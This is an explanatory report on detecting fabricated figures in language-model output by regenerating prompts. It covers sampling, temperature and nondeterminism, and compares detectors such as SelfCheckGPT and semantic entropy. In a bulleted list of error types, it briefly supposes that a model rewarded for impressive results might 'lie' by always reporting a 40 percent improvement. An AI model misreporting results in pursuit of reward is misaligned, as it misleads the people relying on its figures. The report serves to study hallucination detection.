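# Regenerating a Prompt to Check Whether a Language Model's Figures Are Fabricated

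## Why the same prompt gives different numbers

When people give a large language model a prompt, or written request, for a market analysis or a policy brief, the output usually includes percentages, sums, dates and counts. Often the model did not look any of them up. An easy way to check such numbers is resampling, which means running the same prompt again in a fresh conversation to get another independent output and see whether the same numbers appear.

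Suppose a model writes, in a report on small businesses, that "43 percent of firms" have no plan for a cyberattack. The reader runs the same prompt twice more and gets 38 percent, then 61 percent. These results show at least that the prompt does not lead this model to any one number, and that nobody should quote the 43 percent figure based on the report alone. The figure may still be correct, because a number the model made up can happen to match a real survey.

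A "figure" here means a number together with what it measures according to the text. "43 percent of firms have no plan" is a figure, while 43 alone is only a number, which could appear in two runs attached to different claims. A figure is stable if it recurs when someone resamples the prompt, and unstable otherwise.

Invented content in a model's output is usually called hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the term for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative definition, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. They also give a real example similar to the case above. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model also miscounted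 the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering either 2 or 3 in each of ten trials.

### How a model arrives at a digit

A model builds its text out of tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Chance enters when the decoder picks the token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why these systems vary, points out that computing the probabilities need not involve chance, since under controlled conditions the same text gives the same probabilities every time.

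Now consider the moment when the model is about to produce the first digit of a percentage. The table gives made-up probabilities for two prompts. One is the report on firms. The other asks what share of the Earth's surface is water, for which textbooks everywhere give about 71 percent. (The column for temperature 0.5 comes up further down.)

| First digit | Firms, temperature 1 | Firms, temperature 0.5 | Water, temperature 1 |
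|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Chat systems normally use sampling, so the decoder picks each token with the probability the model has given it. The nine possible first digits can be laid side by side along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. The software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the digit it lands on. For the firms at temperature 1, draws of 0.47, 0.22 and 0.80 land on 4, 3 and 6, and the three runs go on to produce 43, 38 and 61. For water, all three draws land on 7.

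The table also shows how often separate runs would agree. Two runs of the firms prompt begin with the same digit about 16 percent of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities), and three runs do so about 3 percent of the time. The second digit must also match for the numbers to agree. For water, the first digits match 94 percent of the time across two runs and 91 percent across three. The basic mechanism is that numbers vary between runs when the distribution is flat and nearly always repeat when it is peaked.

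The *SelfCheckGPT* paper (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which introduced an early method for detecting hallucinations by resampling, explains the link to knowledge with words instead of digits. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model can put most of the probability on "footballer", because Messi probably appeared many times in its training text. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever one the decoder picks is likely to be wrong. But instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, can also concentrate probability on one answer, so a peak doesn't always reflect knowledge.

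Temperature is the setting that controls how far a model strays from its most probable next token. It is a number T by which the software divides every score z before applying softmax, so that the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature increases the differences between scores, and a high one reduces them. In a worked example with four candidate tokens, Hydari and Iqbal give the most likely token a probability of 0.64 at temperature 1, 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and 0.45 at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one, which raises the probability of the 4 in the table from 0.24 to 0.36.

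As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding at that setting, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding would start the firms percentage with a 4 on every run, even though the 4 had a probability of less than one in four. Resampling at temperature 0 therefore hides the spread that the check is supposed to reveal. Manakul and colleagues generated the response they wanted to test at temperature 0, but drew the 20 comparison samples at temperature 1.

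The number depends partly on the text the model has already generated, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next set of probabilities. If one run begins "According to a 2021 survey" and another begins "Industry groups estimate", the probabilities for the digits of a percentage may already differ when the model reaches them. Some models also generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before they reply. That reasoning is also a sequence of tokens, and the model may produce the number there, before the first word that the user sees.

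### Why replies can differ even at temperature 0

The same prompt often gives different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, so every reply gave the same date of birth, May 11, 1918. The replies first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

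The root cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the two 4s are added first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

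The order of the additions can change from one run to the next because the batch size varies. A provider's server handles requests from many users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A reply can thus depend, very slightly, on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, that slight difference is enough to change which one ranks higher, and everything after it may change. A common explanation was that the many processors in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this poorly explains what happens when a model generates text. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication on such a chip 1,000 times, the result was identical every time.

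The lab rewrote the operations responsible so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, compared with 26 seconds under the default software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open program for running models, adopted the approach that same month. By mid-2026, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treated identical outputs as a tractable engineering problem and no longer as a fundamental limit. Each provider still decides whether identical outputs are worth the slower speed.

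In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions 50 times each alongside varying sets of other prompts, and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. The raw scores varied by similar amounts across the whole probability range. The probabilities shifted noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1, where softmax flattens out small changes in the scores. The pattern held for four models and four kinds of chip. Noise of this kind could swap two leading digits with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.23, but it would not displace a 7 with a probability of 0.97. So a figure that changes at temperature 0 points to a near-tie, either at the digit itself or earlier in the text. A figure that stays the same is much weaker evidence, since greedy decoding would have repeated most figures anyway.

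Many users cannot choose the temperature. For earlier Claude models, Anthropic set a default of 1.0 and warned developers that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. This matters little for checking figures, because sampling stays on.

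### What counts as a fresh sample

Regenerating a prompt is informative only if the input is the same and the random draw is new. Either condition can fail without the reader noticing.

Repeating the question in the same conversation, or asking "are you sure?", does not produce an independent sample. The model computes its next probabilities from text that now includes its earlier reply of 43 percent, so another 43 becomes much more likely than it was the first time. A "regenerate" button works if the product removes the old reply before producing the new one. Some chat products also save notes from past conversations and insert them into new ones. This can cause the same problem less visibly, so the reader should switch that feature off before resampling.

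An application may save its reply to a prompt and return the saved copy when the same prompt arrives again. The figures will then match whether or not they were fabricated. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem, because it saves only the processed form of the prompt and the model still generates a new reply.

Developers can also get the same figures twice by reusing a seed, the starting value of the pseudo-random number generator. With the same seed, the same input and tightly controlled computation, a sampling decoder picks the same tokens in the same order. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, which generate matching text from the same seed. Anyone who fixes a seed for reproducibility has to change it between runs, or the second run will repeat the first.

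The wording of the prompt, any attached documents and the model version should be the same in both runs. Web search makes this harder because the second run may retrieve different pages, and a changed figure may then come from the pages rather than the model. Two runs that find the same page may also agree just because both copied from it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying the retrieved material, memory and list of tools when testing whether a result repeats. A casual user can rarely do that, but can turn search off or look at which pages each run cites.

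### What the check needs, and how researchers score it

Resampling needs neither access to the model's internals nor a reference source. The alternatives, as Manakul and colleagues describe them, need either the model's token probabilities, which providers do not always reveal, or an external database, which can only settle claims that it covers. Even fairly formal versions of resampling can work from replies alone. GPT-4 did not yet expose its probabilities when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), so they estimated the spread of its answers by counting how often each meaning came up. On models where they could compare the two methods, counting performed about as well as their standard one.

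Researchers who compare such detectors often report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The detector gives every answer a suspicion score, such as the share of reruns that disagree with it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. With an AUROC of 0.8, the wrong answer gets the higher score in about 80 of 100 such pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones in pairs, it does not depend on how common wrong answers are. In a report where nearly every figure is correct, most of the figures a detector flags may be correct even if its AUROC is high.

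## Unstable, fabricated and false: three different properties

An AUROC for a resampling check measures how well variation between the answers predicts whether they are wrong. Variation and error are separate properties of a figure, and the reasoning that connects them depends on a third property, how the model produced the number.

A figure's stability is the probability that a fresh run of the same prompt, under the same settings, gives it again. This is a property of the model's output distribution, so it can't be measured from one report, and two or three reruns give only a rough estimate. The threshold for calling a figure stable is a choice. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) varies the prompt's layout instead of resampling the same prompt, and counts an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen layouts agree at least 80 percent of the time. In one of its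 examples, two related models made the same mistake on a medical question about a pregnant woman, but behaved differently when the answer options were shuffled. One switched between drugs, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

Groundedness depends on how the model produced the figure. A figure is grounded if it comes from something the model learned in training or received in the prompt, and fabricated if the model wrote it only because a number fits there. One test is whether the model would have written a different figure if the source had given one. If every textbook had said that water covers 64 percent of the Earth's surface, models would presumably write 64, so the 71 is grounded. But a model could write that 43 percent of small firms have no plan for a cyberattack even if nobody had ever surveyed them about it, and that figure would be fabricated.

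A figure is true if it matches the actual value of what it is supposed to measure, however the model produced it. Nobody can say whether "43 percent of firms" is true without knowing which country, year and size of firm it refers to.

In the hallucination benchmark *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separate groundedness from truth. They judge hallucination against the training data and the prompt, and factuality against the outside world. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. That was false by late 2024, after the Paris Games, but it agreed with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In another, a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars, and a model asked where the document puts them answers Paris. The Games were in Paris, but the answer contradicts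 the document. Whether an answer is grounded therefore depends on which source is meant, because "Paris" has a basis in the training data but none in the document.

### The eight combinations

A figure can have any mix of the three properties. Apart from the 71 percent, the examples in this table are invented.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | Every run says that water covers 71 percent of the Earth's surface, as textbooks do. | One run gives a city's population in the 2011 census and another gives it for 2021. Both are right for the year they name. |
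| Grounded and false | A trade body misprinted 12 percent as 21 percent, many websites copied it, and every run gives 21. | Three old web pages give three different wrong lengths for a river, and each run repeats one of them. |
| Fabricated and true | The model learned nothing about a small charity's donors, but every run says that 80 percent give monthly. The charity's records happen to show 80. | Three runs say that 43, 38 and 61 percent of firms have no plan. A survey the model never saw found 43, so the first run is right by luck. |
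| Fabricated and false | Every run says that 80 percent of the charity's donors give monthly. The records show 35. | Three runs say 43, 38 and 61 percent. The survey found 22. |

A reader who resamples learns only whether a figure is probably stable or unstable. Either kind can be grounded or fabricated, and true or false, in any combination, so stability doesn't logically establish a figure's origin or truth. The check is useful only if, in practice, most stable figures are grounded and true and most unstable ones are fabricated and false.

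Setting the temperature to 0 can move the 43 percent from the right-hand column to the left, but it doesn't change what the model has learned about firms or the facts about the firms themselves.

### The argument behind the check

The case for resampling can be set out in four steps:

1. If the model has learned a fact, its samples agree.
2. If it has not learned the fact, its samples differ.
3. So recurrence separates what the model has learned from what it invents.
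4. What the model has learned is mostly true.

If this holds, a figure that keeps coming back is probably true. The website Clarethium makes almost the same argument as steps 1 to 3 in the method notes for an experiment on AI-generated statistics: retrieved numbers should converge, numbers without "a retrieval anchor" should vary, and so a number that varies is consistent with fabrication. Clarethium also concedes that a stable number may be a memorized falsehood and that an unstable one may be real. But in the experiment's results file, it still labels the share of numbers that vary the "fabrication rate", which treats every varying number as fabricated.

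Anyone who says "the number changed, so the model made it up" is relying on step 1. That step holds only if the prompt picks out a single quantity, the model has learned a single value for it, and the model uses that value every time it writes the number. Step 1 fails for both the city with two censuses and the river with three wrong lengths.

Step 2 assumes that a model that doesn't know a figure will spread its probabilities over different numbers. This fails whenever something other than knowledge of the fact pushes the model towards one number, as with the charity's 80 percent. People rely on this step when they say "the number came back, so the model must have learned it". Either step can fail without the other. If only step 1 held, a changed figure would always be fabricated, but a repeated one could be grounded or fabricated. If only step 2 held, a repeated figure would always be grounded,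 but a changed one could be either.

Neither step establishes that a figure is true. A model trained on a library full of misprints could satisfy both and repeat the misprints in every run. Only step 4 concerns truth, and it depends largely on the training text. The sources have to be mostly right about the topic and still up to date, and the model has to reproduce them correctly. These conditions are more likely to hold for the Earth's surface than for a statistic that circulates mainly in marketing material. For the trade body's 21 percent, step 4 fails even though the first two hold.

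People who conclude that a changed figure is false also assume, usually without saying so, that invented numbers are mostly wrong. This is fairly safe for exact percentages, because many values are plausible and only one is correct. It is less safe for small counts, because there are fewer plausible values. If a model has to guess how many stages a project had, and three, four and five are all plausible, it will often be right.

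Some researchers test whether agreement between answers goes with correctness, without asking what the model has learned. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) point out that many methods tacitly assume that answers which resemble the others are more likely to be correct. They turn this assumption into testable statements and find one the most practical: a correct answer to a question is, on average, more similar to the other sampled answers than an incorrect one is. Testing this takes only a set of answers marked right or wrong, and they found that it held widely across eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and database queries. But the correlation doesn't explain why agreement and correctness go together, so it gives little warning of the topics on which agreement will be a poor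 guide to correctness.

### How far the main authors take it

Manakul and colleagues present the first two steps as an intuition and hedge both. If a model has knowledge of a concept, its sampled responses are "likely to be similar", while for hallucinated facts they are "likely to diverge". The paper then defines "factual" as "grounded in valid information", so the term covers both groundedness and truth. Human annotators marked sentences as accurate or inaccurate, so the experiment tested the method against truth and did not establish where each sentence had come from.

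Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. Only the wrong answer is a confabulation, although both come from the same distribution. The method therefore scores each question by how likely it is to produce arbitrary answers.

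They exclude three other kinds of error, which can look the same to a reader but have different causes:

- **Consistent errors learned from bad training data**, such as common misconceptions. The trade body's 21 percent belongs here. *Too Consistent to Detect*, discussed below, has a broader name for any wrong answer that a model repeats.
- **"Lies" told in pursuit of a reward.** If training has rewarded impressive results, for example, a model might report a 40 percent improvement every time, whatever it has learned about the real one.
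- **Systematic failures of reasoning or generalization.** A model might always treat a 20 percent rise followed by a 20 percent fall as no change, when the result is a 4 percent loss. The inputs are grounded, but the conclusion is wrong in every run.

For these reasons they say that their method "does not guarantee factuality". Their tests still count every wrong answer, including the consistent errors the method was not meant to catch, so they treat the scores as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. Someone checking whether a figure is true has no reason to set the consistent errors aside, because they are just as misleading as confabulations.

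*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for an incorrect answer that a model repeats across random samples. The model may have learned the answer or invented it, so the term covers both cells in the table that are stable and false.

The word "confabulation" has since acquired a conflicting meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for a confident error that no rewording of the question and no change of sampling settings corrects. If some version of the question does produce the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The wrong sotorasib answer is a confabulation in the 2024 sense and a semantic illusion in the 2026 sense, because other runs get it right. The 2024 definition excludes the misprinted 21 percent, but the 2026 definition includes it if no rewording or change of sampling settings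 corrects it. An invented percentage that changes on every run and is never right meets both definitions. This report uses "confabulation" in the 2024 sense.

### Can behavior show that a figure is grounded?

A reader can estimate a figure's stability by running the prompt again, and can often look up whether the figure is true. Groundedness is harder to check because it depends on what happened inside the model, and researchers disagree about how much of that they can infer from outputs.

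The best case for behavioral tests comes from Kim and colleagues. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia and other factual questions, using 30 paraphrases of each question and varying the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they counted the knowledge as accessible. With ten paraphrases, about 62 percent of the questions a model had first got wrong passed this test. The paraphrases did not seem to give the answers away, since they added almost no information about the answer, whether or not the question passed. The accessibility labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

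Other work suggests that such labels reflect more than luck in sampling. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorts facts into four groups, from highly known to unknown, by how often a model's samples are correct. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that further training affects these groups differently. For example, training only on highly known facts appeared to make the model worse at recalling weakly known ones.

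But these tests count correct answers, so they measure whether a model can give the true answer. A misprint that the model had learned perfectly would look like ignorance, because the right answer never appears, while a lucky guess would look like knowledge. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Gemma correctly answered only 17 percent of the paraphrases of a typical question that counted as accessible, and Llama only 13 percent. Where there are only a few plausible answers, guessing could do as well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model truly knows something.

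A cleverer approach is to ask questions for which the model cannot have a source. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,000 questions, many of them about invented entities, events after a model's training data ends, or values missing from a supplied document. If a model gives a precise revenue figure for a company that doesn't exist, we know the figure is fabricated without looking inside the model. This approach shows fabrication only for questions designed this way. Şenol and colleagues say their labels are not a direct observation of what a model knows internally.

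The strongest evidence against relying on outputs is in Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and scoring them all:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If the one correct answer outscores three of the four wrong ones, K is 0.75. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a simple classifier applied to its internal state. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, K was on average 40 percent higher, in relative terms, with the classifier's scores than with the output probabilities. In 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples.

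This is a problem for step 1, since a model can apparently store a fact and still give varying wrong answers. It is less of a problem for groundedness, because if the model stores a fact but does not use it to produce its numbers, those numbers can still be fabricated.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, come closest to testing the argument itself, because they sorted errors by how the model produced them. They asked two open models for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from using the person's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. A large shift meant the answer relied on something the model had learned about that person. An example would be saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name often appears with the city's. A small shift meant the model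 was filling in a name or date almost at random.

They then drew five samples per question and scored how well the samples agreed. Agreement separated correct answers from the nearly random errors with an AUROC of about 0.84, but from the errors based on learned associations with only about 0.62. Results were almost the same for both models. Agreement therefore seems to track the use of learned material fairly well and truth much less well. This supports steps 1 and 2 as rough tendencies and suggests that the main weakness is in step 4. The errors that agreement misses are also more common on familiar subjects. For one of the models, nearly 30% of wrong answers about the people with the most Wikipedia page views were based on learned associations, compared with about 1% for those with the fewest.

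However, the match with "grounded" isn't exact. A model that links Obama with Chicago hasn't necessarily learned any statement that he was born there. Similarly, a model might attach a real percentage to the wrong quantity, having learned the number but not that it applied to that quantity. Such cases fall somewhere between grounded and fabricated.

Researchers can also look for an answer's basis in the model's training data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts how often word sequences from the prompt and the answer occur in that data, and reports that prompts with more frequent wording lead to fewer hallucinations on average. This method requires access to the training data, which most companies do not publish. The counts would also be weak evidence about a number, because "43 percent" must occur in many documents about other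 things.

Ganesh and colleagues use terms that don't require them to say what a model knows. They call inconsistent answers "randomness", even when some of them are correct, and call wrong answers that persist across prompts "prompt-agnostic errors". They think an inconsistent answer does similar harm whether the model is guessing or has trouble retrieving something it learned. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to quote a figure, who can look up whether it is true without knowing where the model got it.

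## How repeated answers are compared

Checking whether a figure reappears requires a rule for what counts as the same figure. The simplest rule is to compare the numbers in two outputs. Other options are to compare whole sentences, or to ask the model one fixed question several times and compare its answers. The same two runs can agree under one rule and disagree under another.

### Matching bare numbers

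To match bare numbers, a script lists every number in each output and calculates what share of the first list also appears in the second. Clarethium's experiment on AI-generated statistics uses this method. It takes little computation and needs no second model.

A script that compares numbers as text can find false matches and miss real ones. Suppose one answer states that 43 percent of firms have no plan for a cyberattack, and the next states that 43 percent of attacks begin with an email. The script counts 43 as a match, although the two statistics are unrelated. Round percentages, recent years and small counts are especially likely to match by accident, because almost any long report contains numbers like 10, 50 and 2025. The script also misses matches between equivalent figures written differently, such as "1.2 million" and "1,200,000", or "43 percent have no plan" and "57 percent have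 a plan".

Standardizing how numbers are written before comparing them removes some false mismatches. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested how consistently five models handle financial tasks, such as answering questions about banks' annual filings. Its method strips commas, puts percentages and signs into a standard form, and then records a discrepancy if a number differs by more than 5 percent or if the two outputs cite different sources. Numbers can still match by accident because the software doesn't record what each one measures. That is probably a minor problem when the prompt asks for one item in a bank's accounts, but a major one in a long report where the model chooses its own statistics.

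### Matching sentences

Comparing sentences keeps each number next to the words that say what it measures. SelfCheckGPT, the method that Manakul and colleagues introduced, does this in four steps:

1. The model writes a response to the prompt.
2. The same model answers the same prompt another N times. In the main test, N was 20.
3. For each sentence in the response, and for each sample, the software asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and any other reply scores 0.5.
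4. The software averages these scores over the samples.

If xᵢₙ is the score of sentence i against sample n, the suspicion score of the sentence is

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

Suppose 3 of 20 samples support the sentence about the 43 percent, 16 do not, and the model's reply about the last one is unclear. The score is (16 + 0.5) / 20, or about 0.83.

Comparing a sentence with each of 20 samples takes 20 extra model calls, so Manakul and colleagues also tried scores that need less computation. The "unigram" version counts how often each token occurs in the response and all the samples together, and turns the counts into probabilities. The sentence's score is the negative logarithm of the probability of its rarest token. Suppose there are 21 texts of 200 tokens each, or 4,200 tokens in all. If 43 occurs only once, in the original response, its probability is 1/4,200 and the sentence scores at least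 8.3. If 43 occurs once in every text, it contributes only 5.3. This suits figures fairly well, since an invented number may easily be the rarest token in its sentence. But the count includes every 43 in the samples, whatever it refers to, so unrelated uses of the number can lower the score of an invented figure.

Manakul and colleagues tested these scores in 2023 on 238 Wikipedia-style biographies by GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Human annotators labeled 516 of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, 631 as having minor inaccuracies and 761 as having major ones. The prompt-based score reached an AUC-PR of 93.42 at finding inaccurate sentences, compared with 85.63 for the unigram score.

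AUC-PR stands for "area under the precision-recall curve". Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that the detector flags. AUC-PR is roughly the average precision as the detector goes from flagging only the most suspect sentences to flagging all of them. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of sentences that are inaccurate, so the baseline varies with the dataset, unlike with AUROC. Here 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences were inaccurate, which makes the baseline for the 93.42 score 72.96.

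The same method looks much weaker when the target is rarer. The last row of the table comes from *FactSelfCheck*, in which Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) ran SelfCheckGPT on a second set of texts covering a wider range of subjects.

| What the detector had to find | Random guessing | SelfCheckGPT, prompt-based |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate sentences in the GPT-3 biographies | 72.96 | 93.42 |
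| Accurate sentences in the same biographies | 27.04 | 67.09 |
| Major inaccuracies, leaving out wholly invented biographies | 29.72 | 53.19 |
| Hallucinated sentences in the second set of texts | 21.70 | 46.91 |

Sawczyn and colleagues used a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, to compare the sentences, but the change of model doesn't explain the low score, because they got 93.60 with it on the original biographies. A report in which most figures are right is more like the data in the last two rows than the data in the first.

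Sentence matching scores each sentence as a whole, even if it contains several figures. "In 2024, 43 percent of the country's 2.1 million small firms had no plan" contains three numbers. If only the 2.1 million changes between runs, the whole sentence is scored as unsupported, and the reader can't tell from the score which number to look up. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that a single sentence can mix true and false information.

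#### When the comparison overlooks the number

Some methods of comparing sentences are barely affected by a change in a figure. One version of SelfCheckGPT uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are by comparing a language model's internal representations of their words. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *FinNuE* that BERTScore gave a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical, to a sentence reporting a 2% revenue increase and one reporting a 20% increase. It also rated "increased by 4%" as closer to "increased by 40%" than to "increased by 3.56%". The tokens 4 and 40 look alike, whereas the tokenizer splits 3.56 into pieces.

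BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to how much a number changes. When Huang and colleagues altered the number in a sentence in several ways, it ranked the nearest number above the farthest in 83 to 92 percent of cases. But when they compared changes across different sentences, using their harder set of edits, it did no better than chance, so no single cutoff would reliably separate changed figures from unchanged ones. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and found that they too generally capture numerical detail poorly.

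Asking a language model to compare the sentences should work better, but some models mishandle numbers in this task too. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in claims and asked models whether the claims were true. When the altered number was negative, most models were right only 30 to 50 percent of the time, and many dismissed the minus sign as a typo. Including one example of each kind of alteration in the prompt helped substantially. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), models trained to check claims also did very badly on negative numbers if they had seen only unaltered claims, but training on altered claims brought them close to perfect accuracy. Both studies tested claims against evidence and did not compare repeated runs, but the tasks are similar enough that, as a precaution, a comparison prompt should include an example in which only the number differs and the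 right reply is "no".

#### Scoring one fact at a time

Newer methods break sentences into smaller units. Sawczyn and colleagues turn each sentence into facts with three parts, such as (small firms, share without a plan, 43 percent). In the simplest version, the suspicion score of a fact is

H = 1 − (samples containing the fact) / (all samples)

so a fact that appears in 3 of 20 samples scores 0.85. Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the fact. On facts from the GPT-3 biographies, that version reached an AUC-PR of 93.41. SelfCheckGPT, which had to borrow its scores from the surrounding sentences, reached 86.18, and guessing gave about 66. GPT-4o labeled the 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia, so some labels may be wrong.

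In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) also found that smaller units work better. They tested five models on two sets of prompts, one asking for biographies and the other for facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. The best scores for single claims had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and the prompts, compared with 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences.

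Scoring facts separately ignores the fact that figures in a report often depend on each other. If a model writes that 43 percent of 2.1 million firms have no plan, and later that "some 900,000 firms are exposed", the later figure is reliable only if the earlier ones are. *IUQ* (2026) accounts for this by raising the suspicion scores of claims that follow an inconsistent one, with smaller increases for claims further away.

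### Matching answers to one fixed question

Comparison is easier when the prompt asks for only one thing, because each answer then contains one figure and there is no doubt about what it measures. Farquhar and colleagues score such answers with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread over different meanings. The "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at temperature 1.
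2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "1998" and "It opened in 1998" do. A language model judges whether they do.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers, pₖ.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares: SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose that someone asks ten times when a factory opened, and the model answers 1998 seven times, 1997 twice and 2001 once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

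SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If all ten answers had agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten had differed, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, with "naive" entropy, calculated from the probabilities of the exact wording, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. They used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics, and six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Each score used ten answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy. These models are old now,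 but the gain came from grouping answers by meaning, which is needed whatever the model.

The grouping is imperfect. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groups with a human rater's. When a language model judged which answers implied each other, its groups scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on three measures of agreement with the rater's, where 1 is a perfect match. The entropy also tends to be too low, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes in an overview of these methods. One reason is that a small set of answers misses meanings the model rarely produces.

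Semantic entropy is also limited as a check on a number because it scores the question rather than each answer. The score would be 0.80 nats whether the report under review said 2001 or 1998, although nine of the ten answers contradict 2001 and only three contradict 1998. A more useful measure here is the share of answers that agree with the report's figure, which is 0.1 for 2001 and 0.7 for 1998.

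Entropy also ignores the distance between answers. If the tenth answer had been 1901 instead of 2001, the entropy would still be 0.80 nats, but the standard deviation would rise from about 1 year to 29. The fact-level score of Sawczyn and colleagues ignores distance too, since it depends only on whether a fact appears in a sample. A reader with ten numerical answers can list them in order and see whether they cluster around one value or are scattered over a wide range.

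### A changed value or a changed choice of content

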